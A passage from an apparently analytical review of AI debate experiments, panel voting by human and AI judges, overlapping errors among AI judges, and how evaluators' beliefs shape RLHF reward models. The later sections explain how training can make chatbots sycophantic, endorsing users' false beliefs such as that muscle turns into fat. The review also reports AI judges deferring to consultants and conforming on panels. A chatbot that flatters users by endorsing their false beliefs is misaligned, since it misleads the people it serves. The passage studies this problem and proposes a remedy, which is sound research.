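The experiments used different AI models, subjects and judges but showed the same pattern. Judges who started out right were much less likely to switch after a debate than after a consultancy, while those who started out wrong were about equally likely to switch after either. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 4 of 38 judges who started out right changed their minds after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people.

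Their consultancy results look a lot like deference. If judges deferred blindly, about half would change their answers, whether they started right or wrong. Of the 80 judges, 34 did, at nearly the same rate in both groups. Average confidence rose by 16 points, from 57 to 73, compared with 10 points after a debate. To confirm that this was deference, one would need results split by whether the consultant was right or wrong, as in Rahman and colleagues' tables, and not only by whether the judges' general beliefs were true or false.

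### How much of a belief was there to correct?

Carro and colleagues avoided subjects like COVID-19 because they reasoned that people are more prone to confirmation bias on familiar topics, and they wanted to know whether debate works when beliefs are weaker. Their experiment is therefore not a fair test of debate's effect on contested beliefs. Someone who had never heard of mirror molecules still had to say whether scientists had made any, and may have guessed. A few minutes later, the experimenters counted the answer as the person's general belief.

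The judges' beliefs were somewhat consistent. Across the human experiments, their general and specific answers pointed the same way 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated guesses. But their average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, so they were less certain than someone who has argued about a topic like vaccines for years.

The researchers suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. They offer this to explain why their AI judges gained less than people did, but it also applies to their human judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly observes that in earlier experiments, debate tended to look good when judges had no access to the relevant evidence. If this explanation is right, many of the 19 judges who switched to the right answer were learning about a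 subject for the first time more than they were abandoning a false belief.

One of the rules also made the debates easier to judge. The experimenters required each debater to argue in line with the matching general statement, so that the two sides would not drift towards the same position in different words. The debater with the false answer about American policy therefore also had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. The opponent could reply that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, which was enough for a judge who had heard of Concorde to decide the debate. Without this rule, a competent liar would admit that Concorde existed and lie only about the policy.

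Consultants had to follow the same rule, so it doesn't bias the comparison between formats. Two other differences might. Debate judges read a finished transcript, whereas consultancy judges had a conversation, and people may be readier to believe someone who has answered their own questions. Debate judges also earned more on average, at £16.93 an hour against £11.48, which could have made them more careful. (The gap may partly reflect how quickly people finished.)

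### Weak evidence that corrections spread

If a debate changes what someone believes about a subject, it should also affect their answers to related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people. Each person answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

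They got 58.4% of these new questions right. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because 57.6% of people correctly answered the question they had read about. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, so debate could have helped much less on the new questions. Accuracy on the new questions was also not significantly above 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

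The 50.6% these people scored beforehand can't serve as a baseline either, because it was on different questions. The experiment needed a group who answered the new questions without having read any debate. If that group had scored 55%, the transfer effect would be very small.

Any transfer would also be of an easy kind. Once a debate has mentioned that Concorde carried passengers, a reader could answer the question about the accident just by remembering that fact. Judges with a false general belief ended at 48% on the new questions, up from the 31% they had scored on the original ones. That is what we would expect from people who have become unsure rather than adopted the true view. This is a weaker result than the paper's title implies, though doubt could still be useful to someone overseeing an AI, since it might prompt them to check.

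### How the three views fare

In both experiments, judges who started wrong switched about three times as often as judges who started right, which supports the view that opposing arguments correct beliefs. Random changes of mind can't easily explain this, because they would affect both groups. But judges who started wrong did no better in debate than in consultancy in either experiment, although defenders of debate expected them to. A debate opponent supplies the objections that a lying consultant leaves out, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 45% of judges who started wrong switched in debate, compared with 19% with a lying consultant. Debate also supplies objections to the truth, which a judge with an honest consultant never hears, and the two effects cancelled out.

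The results contradict the view that new arguments mostly confirm old beliefs, which would predict few switches, and no more among wrong judges than right ones. They fit the milder view that people only discount unwelcome evidence, since confident judges switched less and some of those who stayed wrong grew surer. But confident judges would also switch less under Kovařík and Carey's formula, which assumes perfect fairness. Under that formula, a mistaken judge can become more certain only if the false side argued better in that debate. Experimenters could check whether it did by asking undecided readers to judge the same transcripts.

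Deference explains consultancy well. When Rahman and colleagues' consultant was right, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions, and when it was wrong, in 37%. This also reveals how much debate's advantage depends on the assumption that a single adviser is right only half the time. If judges had reacted in the same way to a better adviser, then:

accuracy = P(consultant right) × 84% + P(consultant wrong) × 37%

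A consultant who was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate, and one who was right 90% of the time would have brought judges' accuracy to 79%. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right on 88% of sentences, so advisers of this quality exist. For someone checking whether a claim about masks is true, one good adviser may well be better than a debate. For oversight, the figure that matters is the 37%. The same judges had been right on those claims 61% of the time before they got any help.

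### What a better experiment would include

Neither study had a control group that answered twice without help. Rahman and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of what such a group would do: when a judge was right and the consultant agreed, the judge still ended up wrong in 14 of 135 sessions. People apparently change true-or-false answers for no good reason about a tenth of the time, so the 15% of right answers lost in debates may be close to the minimum. A control group would also show how often wrong judges correct themselves on a second look. They might do so more often than right judges switch to wrong answers, since people who guess badly may suspect that they have.

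The order of the sessions is a more serious weakness in Rahman and colleagues' study. They ran all the consultancies first, then brought back 51 of the 68 judges for debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judging by their first answers, these 51 knew hardly any more about COVID-19 than the full group. But they had already practiced questioning GPT-4o, and the qualities they were chosen for probably help people resist bad arguments. Comparing the same 51 people in both formats would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice. Carro and colleagues' study didn't have this problem and found the same pattern, which is reassuring.

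A debate also contains about twice as much argument as a consultancy with the same number of rounds. Judges may benefit only from seeing a case for each side, and not from the rebuttals. Jain and colleagues found something similar in fact-checking, where showing an argument for each verdict removed the harm done by wrong advice but did not raise accuracy. Stopping some debates after the opening statements would show whether rebuttal matters. Comparing debate with a single AI that sets out both cases would also show this. The single AI would cost less to run than a debate, and people can already ask a chatbot to argue both sides.

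Carro and colleagues chose not to report how the debaters themselves would have answered the questions, because a debater's skill at defending a falsehood matters too. But in their group's earlier experiment on moral questions, models won more often when they argued for a position they had said they held. If the same is true of facts, judges may be picking up the model's own opinion from the quality of the arguments. They would then be deferring to the model indirectly, and would be misled on the questions it gets wrong. Researchers could check by asking the model each question directly and reporting separately the debates on questions it answers incorrectly.

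In both experiments, one side was always right, but in practice both may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested this with an AI judge and pairs of models that proposed solutions to programming problems. When neither solution was correct, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. They think two confident opponents made it seem to the judge that one of them must be right. Human judges might be less easily misled, but those in these studies could not choose "neither", so the results don't show whether they are.

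Neither experiment covers contested values. Carro and colleagues deliberately left out subjective questions because a change of view on them would not show that anyone's judgement had improved. The main benefit of debate in these studies would also be harder to count as a benefit on such questions. Judges changed their answers in about a quarter of Rahman and colleagues' debates and more than a third of their consultancies, and changing less often helped because most first answers were right. Debate would presumably also keep more people at their initial view on whether a mask mandate is worth its burdens than consultancy would, regardless of how carefully they had thought about it.

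## Whether panels and AI judges cancel out individual beliefs

Most judges keep their initial answer after a debate, so a single judge's false belief can decide the verdict. Several judges could vote instead, and AI judges are cheap enough to make this practical on a large scale. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a vote can be more or less accurate than a single judge, depending on how often the judges are right and whether they make the same mistakes.

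### When a majority beats one judge

Suppose three judges each have the same chance p of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

majority accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time (21.6% when all three are right, plus 43.2% when exactly two are). If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. If each is right only 40% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

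Judges who never talk to each other can still make the same errors if they share a misconception. Suppose each judge has a 75% chance of being right on 70 out of 100 questions, but a popular myth cuts that chance to 25% on the other 30.

| Number of judges voting | Right on the 70 ordinary questions | Right on the 30 myth questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 64% |
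| 11 | 97% | 3% | 69% |

The panel's overall accuracy improves even though it loses nearly all of its correct answers on the myth questions, so anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would think the panel was working well.

When a panel votes on a question of values, the result shows what most members prefer but not whether they are right. Whose values a training panel should represent is a separate problem.

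### People voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming panels after their experiments were over. They sorted 216 people from three experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out what each group would have decided. With each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so weighting led only two more of the 72 groups to the right answer.

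The rise of about 19 points overstates the benefit of voting, because the individual members themselves improved by 13 points. Voting also lowers accuracy that is below 50% and raises accuracy that is above it, so it exaggerates a change that crosses 50%. Final accuracy is a fairer comparison. Across all 324 people in the three experiments, individuals were right 59% of the time after the debate, so a simple vote added about 4 points and a weighted vote about 7. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach 63% by simple vote, about the same as these groups did. This suggests that these people's errors were fairly independent, though 72 groups are too few to be sure.

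The results look different when split by what people believed about the general topic. The table sorts groups by what most of their members believed.

| General belief | Individuals, before → after debate | Simple vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 65% → 70% | 67% → 83% | 72% → 86% |
| False | 28% → 44% | 19% → 42% | 19% → 44% |

Voting after the debate helped the groups that mostly held the true belief and had no effect on the others. Voting before the debate made those other groups worse, so where people shared a false belief, all the correction came from the debate. Each row covers only 36 groups, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is what the formula predicts.

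Weighting by confidence can work because confident people are right more often. After the debate, 74% of people whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of the whole sample. The confident judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment also started out more accurate than the rest, so the pattern is not limited to unfamiliar subjects. Weighting by confidence would fail on any question where the people who believe a myth are also the most confident.

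People became more confident after discussion without becoming clearly more accurate, which is a sign of amplification. In one experiment, 127 people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people each held a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy went from 54% to 57%, not a significant change, while their confidence rose from 71 to 76. Members of the human groups had few new facts to offer one another, however, because they had all just read the same debate.

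When judges share a transcript, one clever false argument can also lead all of them to the same mistake. Giving each panel member a separate debate on the same question would reduce this risk, but a panel of three would need three debates.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

The AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left few false beliefs to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading a debate. The researchers therefore assigned beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation. They told some judges that they held a true general belief about the topic and others that they held a false one, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The rest of the procedure was the same as for the human judges. None of the five models is a current leader.

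| Judge | Accuracy with a true belief | Accuracy with a false belief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

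Claude's overall accuracy hardly changed, because judges with true beliefs got better while judges with false beliefs got worse. Neither change was significant by itself, but the same pattern appeared in all seven of the researchers' panel experiments with AI judges, and it was much stronger in GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead got better when its judges had false beliefs, and debate corrected about a sixth of their answers.

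Claude reacted very differently to a single consultant than to a debate. With a consultant, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its prior belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false. Claude seems to have deferred to the consultant, who was right half the time. In a debate, one side always defends what the judge already believes, as was the case for the human judges.

These results may not show how beliefs respond to debate, because the models may only have been following instructions. The system prompt included an instruction to "respond authentically from this perspective". A further prompt after the debate required each judge to take its belief into account and not rely on general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model could obey by staying in character or by following the arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge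 that judges may have seen these instructions as conflicting.

Claude was first asked only which statement was correct. The instruction to weigh the belief came only with the final question, so some of Claude's movement toward its assigned beliefs could have happened without any debate.

The instruction can't fully explain the results, though, because Claude got the same instruction after talking to a consultant and moved away from its assigned beliefs. All five models also got the same prompts, yet false-belief judges got worse with GPT-5.2 and better with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps the models resolved the conflict in different ways. A study could separate the effects of the instruction and the debate by asking some judges the final question with the instruction but no debate, and others with a debate but no instruction.

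The judges' confidence is another sign of role-play. It fell after the debate with every model and both kinds of belief, even where the answers moved closer to the assigned belief. In the panel experiments, matching the assigned belief added about 10 points to a judge's confidence in an answer, while being correct added only 3.5. Weighting these judges' votes by confidence would therefore mostly favor votes that match the judge's assigned belief.

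For small models, the order of the arguments could matter more than the assigned belief. Gemma-3-4B judges with a true belief were right 77% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, they were right 95% of the time if the true side's argument came first and 29% of the time if it came second. Depending on the order used, an experiment with only one order could have shown a large gain or a large drop in accuracy.

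### Conformity on AI panels

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. Some panels were made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In each panel, the researchers gave a bare majority of the judges a true belief and the rest a false one, or the reverse.

Judges on three-judge Claude panels tended to conform. Those in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%.

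Forcing agreement also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 44%. The loss came from panels where most judges had a true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Much of this drop may reflect deadlock rather than panels switching to wrong answers, because a panel that failed to agree counted as wrong. About 16 panels failed to agree, and the true-majority panels lost 20 correct answers in all.

When panels of Claude judges were not forced to agree, minority judges with a true belief gave up a right answer more often (26%) than minority judges with a false belief adopted one (18%). The researchers suggest this could challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak because the gap was not statistically significant and the judges were told to argue from their assigned beliefs.

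Diverse panels, which mixed five models and gave each judge a random demographic profile, did better than all-Claude panels. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of all-Claude panels of the same size fell from 51% to 48%. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the profiles.

Part of the diverse panels' benefit may have come from starting with more right answers. Some of the non-Claude models were less willing to go along with a false belief. Even on diverse seven-judge panels where four judges had been assigned one, 57% of the judges' answers were right before the debate, compared with 45% on the equivalent Claude panels. Conformity helps when most of a panel is right. This may not explain all of the benefit, since minority judges on the diverse seven-judge panels switched more than twice as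 often when they were wrong (28%) as when they were right (11%). But that difference could also come from conformity, because wrong judges would have faced lopsided majorities more often, and a judge outnumbered six to one is probably under more pressure than one outnumbered four to three.

Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy with any method.

### AI judges that imitate real people

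Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating people with prior beliefs were more accurate than both human judges and an AI judge without a profile. They had GPT-4o imitate the people in their COVID-19 experiment, giving each AI judge one real person's age, education, politics and other details, along with that person's answers to 13 questions about the virus. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% if they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile was right 69.8% of the time.

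Carro and colleagues gave their AI judges beliefs that nearly dictated the answer. For example, a judge who thinks nobody has built a supersonic airliner can hardly accept that the United States banned them. Rahman and colleagues gave their judges profiles containing general attitudes, which, as with the human judges, had little to do with many of the claims. Their prompts also told the judge to question the evidence and determine the truth, and didn't tell it to weigh its beliefs or set aside what it knew. These judges therefore had much less to overcome, so their 78.5% accuracy doesn't show that debate corrects false beliefs in AI judges.

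The profiles may not explain why these judges beat plain GPT-4o, because the prompt that contained the profile also had stricter rules about evidence. The judge had to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source, and to note important claims that lacked proper evidence. Plain GPT-4o got milder advice. Using the same evidence rules for both would show how much the profile contributes.

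The profiles also did not make the AI judges agree more with the people they were imitating. On the same debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge 66.1% of the time with a profile and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree on about 61% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. Poor imitation doesn't matter if the goal is accuracy, but an organisation can't rely on a panel like this to predict how sceptics among the public would judge an AI's answer.

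### How much AI judges' mistakes overlap

Several papers from 2026 measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

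A standard formula turns this overlap into a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average error correlation ρ, which is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always err on the same items, then:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For Kohli's nine judges, ρ was 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. With the same ρ, adding more judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

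*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to judges choosing the better of two AI answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel checking labels for online shopping.

| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
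| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the table, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another.

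Asking one model the same question several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations above 0.94 between repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model. On one test, using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found that a jury of three small models marking answers against a known solution gained only 0.06 percentage points. Having the judges debate each other lowered accuracy in every version tested.

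AI judges can also share confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer.

Some of this overlap may come from the answer keys. If a key is wrong, every judge who gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues checked this by randomly changing up to 10% of the answers in their key, which barely affected the correlation. But that check can't rule out systematic errors in a key. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the key and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be a consistent but defensible reading of the sentences.

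Effective votes are also a poor guide to whether a panel is worth having. The *SynthAVE* panel had only 2.6 effective votes but still beat every individual judge. Weak judges can add independence by making mistakes that no other judge makes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five weak open models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three leading models from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%.

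People seem to share fewer errors than models do. In Kohli's comparison, human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, while the models gave 2.2 to 2.5. Adding a few people to an AI panel might therefore help more than adding several models, provided the people know enough about the subject to be right where the models are wrong.

The average correlation between judges can be low even when some of them share a false belief. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in one part of a panel, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. A seven-member panel might look independent across hundreds of ordinary questions but fail on the few where four members believe the same myth. To detect this, researchers would have to test the panel on known misconceptions and report those results separately.

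## What happens when evaluators' beliefs become training data

A panel whose members share a false belief gets one verdict wrong, but a chatbot trained on the panel's choices may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. How often it does so depends on how many evaluators held the belief and how strongly the training favors the answers they preferred.

### From choices to scores

In RLHF, evaluators usually compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. People can't compare every answer a chatbot might write, so developers fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer and predicts which of two answers people would choose. The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

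P(people choose answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of answers 1 and 2. If they are equal, the probability that an evaluator prefers answer 1 is 50%. It rises to 62% if r₁ is higher by 0.5, and to 88% if r₁ is higher by 2. Developers look for the scores that best fit evaluators' choices. If 62 of 100 evaluators prefer answer 1, the best-fitting difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.49.

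The developers then train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. If this training worked perfectly, each possible answer would end up with a probability proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β is the optimisation strength. At β = 0 the chatbot is unchanged, and as β grows, it gives the highest-scoring answers more often.

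The gap between two scores reflects how evaluators' choices split, but not why. A 62–38 split could come from 62 convinced people disagreeing with 38 equally convinced ones, or from 24 convinced people and 76 who guessed. Some developers keep only the majority's choice, so a 51–49 split looks the same as unanimity. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that training on such pooled labels rewards decisive answers equally, whether or not people largely agreed.

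### Evaluators' backgrounds and attitudes

Researchers knew before chatbots became popular that labels depend on who gives them. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues asked politically and demographically diverse people to rate how toxic social media posts were. Conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Averaging over all the posts would hide much of these differences because they go in opposite directions.

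*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) made it possible to study similar differences in feedback on chatbots. It contains 1,500 people's ratings, many of them on controversial or value-laden subjects, and links each rating to a profile of the rater. The researchers deliberately gave raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) examined whether these differences carry over into trained models, using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people to train models on different groups' feedback. On measures of emotional awareness and toxicity, models trained on liberal participants' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points better than models trained on conservatives' feedback. The difference was 4.7 points between White and Black participants' feedback and 3.4 between women's and men's. The results show that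 the choice of evaluators matters, but they don't establish that one group judges better, because what counts as a better score is itself a human judgment.

Current evidence on harm judgements comes largely from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were. The researchers chose many of the prompts because people were likely to disagree about them. Education and past experience of toxic behaviour helped explain who disagreed, but the effects depended on the prompt's topic. A developer therefore can't correct for an evaluator's background by adding a fixed number of points to all their ratings.

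### Mistakes, unstable opinions and differences in values

Two evaluators can disagree about a chatbot's answer for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The table illustrates these with a hypothetical reply about whether a city should require masks.

| Reason for the disagreement | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual mistake | One evaluator wrongly thinks the reply's filtration figures are false | Show both evaluators the source and ask again |
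| Unstable opinion | An evaluator gives the reply 40 points on Monday and 75 on Friday | Repeat the question later or reword it |
| Different readings of the question | One takes "helpful" to mean informative, the other reassuring | Ask what each was scoring |
| Different values | They agree on the facts and the question, but not on how much freedom matters | The disagreement survives the other three checks |

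If a developer pools all these ratings, the reward model cannot distinguish them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even methods designed to respect diverse preferences can select a single target from several acceptable answers.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether people have a preference at all before deciding how to combine preferences. In the PRISM data, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as showing no real preference, because the exchange contained so little to have a view about. In another 32%, they thought people had made up their minds on the spot. For example, someone rated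 a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the next.

These percentages describe only the 44 inconsistent cases, and the classification depends on the researchers' interpretation. The researchers also compared each person's ratings of pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Most people were therefore fairly consistent, even on hard cases, but a minority changed their ratings a lot when the wording changed.

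Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent evaluators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so removing the inconsistent evaluators makes the verdicts stricter as well as less noisy.

The 18.6% may overstate the effect. In the paper's appendix, the researchers simulate panels of five people. The majority verdict flips on 17 of the 150 prompts if all five come from the consistent half, and on 11 if they all come from the inconsistent half. The headline figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent evaluators alone flipped the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

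The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts. But two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who thinks it harmless to explain how schools record grades, but harmful to reveal named pupils' grades, will look inconsistent for making a sensible distinction. Removing such people could remove considered views along with guesses. Politics, age, education and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter doesn't appear to exclude a recognisable group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model.

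AI help could make these problems harder to see. If evaluators copy a suggested rating, they will give the same answer when asked again, so an unstable opinion will look firm. Giving evaluators evidence about a disputed fact is safer than suggesting a rating, because it can correct factual mistakes without prescribing how to weigh freedom against safety.

Working conditions might also affect many evaluators in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change which answers people prefer. Averaging their ratings wouldn't remove a shift that most evaluators share. The paper proposes ways to test for this effect but has no data yet, so it remains a hypothesis.

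### When agreeing with the user earns a higher score

Evaluators can also make a chatbot sycophantic without favouring either side of any debate. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in human preference data that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on such a preference makes a chatbot more sycophantic.

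They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising. For each possible answer, A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. With r as the answer's score, training changes the share of endorsing answers by:

change = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the answers the chatbot would have given before training. If endorsing answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than answers overall, the covariance is positive and sycophancy rises. Sycophancy falls if correcting answers have the higher-than-average weight.

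When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly β × Cov(A, r), which is positive exactly when endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The covariance condition therefore reduces to this simpler one, the mean-gap condition.

With stronger optimisation, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's answers endorse the false belief and all score 1. The other 60% correct it. Nine in ten of these corrections score 0 and one in ten is excellent and scores 5, so they average 0.5. At β = 0.1, the share of endorsing answers rises slightly, from 40% to 41%, because they score higher on average. At β = 2, it falls below 1%, because the chatbot nearly always gives one of the excellent corrections. Similarly, if a rare flattering answer scores high enough, strong optimisation can make the chatbot endorse the false belief nearly every time.

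The scores come from evaluators' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that the scores depend on how people choose between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. They convert the probability of choosing the endorsing answer into log-odds and average over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, a positive average means that endorsing answers score higher on average. If the formula fits only roughly, this still holds as long as the average log-odds are large enough compared with the error in the fit.

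A simple majority for the endorsing answers isn't enough to make their average log-odds positive. Suppose evaluators compare each of ten endorsing answers with a correction. They choose nine of the endorsing answers 60% of the time each, but choose the tenth, which is absurdly flattering, only 1% of the time. They prefer endorsement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds is slightly below zero because their strong dislike of the tenth answer outweighs their mild preference for the other nine.

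### How a 62% preference can raise false answers from 40% to 64%

Evaluators might have two reasons to favour answers that endorse a false belief. They may know the belief is false but find a supportive answer kinder or more pleasant. Or they may hold the belief themselves, so the endorsing answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues call the second reason self-agreement, and it is how an evaluator's own prior belief enters training.

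They suspect, but haven't tested, that self-agreement does the most damage when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when a chatbot user clicks a thumbs-up button. Anyone who expresses a false belief in a prompt then judges the answer to it, whereas separate evaluators would include people who don't share the belief.

A worked example shows how much the choice of evaluators could matter. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the endorsing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. If 70% of evaluators hold the belief, they choose the endorsing answer 62% of the time overall (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), which gives a reward gap of about 0.5. If all endorsing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, Shapira and colleagues' formula becomes:

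new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(β × gap)

A chatbot that endorses the belief in 40% of its answers has odds of 0.67 of endorsing it. With β = 2 and a gap of 0.49, training multiplies these odds by about 2.7, to 1.8, so the chatbot then endorses the belief in 64% of its answers. The table compares this result with those for two other groups of evaluators.

| Evaluators | How often they choose the endorsing answer | Reward gap | Share of endorsing answers at β = 1 | At β = 2 | At β = 4 |
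|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% hold the false belief | 38% | −0.49 | 29% | 20% | 9% |
| 70% hold it | 62% | 0.49 | 52% | 64% | 83% |
| All hold it, because they wrote the prompts | 80% | 1.39 | 73% | 91% | 99% |

No evaluator in the table becomes more biased or more confident. The 62% figure stays constant, and all of the growth happens in training. This differs from the amplification of a judge's belief defined at the start, and an experiment that measured only the judges would not detect it.

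The effect also depends on how often the chatbot endorsed the false belief before training. Conditions that raise that share from 40% to 64% would raise it from 2% to only 5%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that when a model is very likely to give the right answer whatever the user says, few of its answers endorse the user's false belief, so training has few to reinforce.

The same formula applies to contested values, where neither answer is false. Suppose 62% of evaluators prefer answers that favour a mask mandate, and a chatbot initially favours the mandate half the time. At β = 1, its answers end up matching the evaluators' 62–38 split. At β = 4, it favours the mandate 88% of the time. Strong optimisation can therefore make a minority view much rarer in a chatbot's answers than among the evaluators, even if the evaluators perfectly represent the public.

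### Taking points off for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves evaluators' choices alone and corrects the scores instead. On prompts that express a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses it. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

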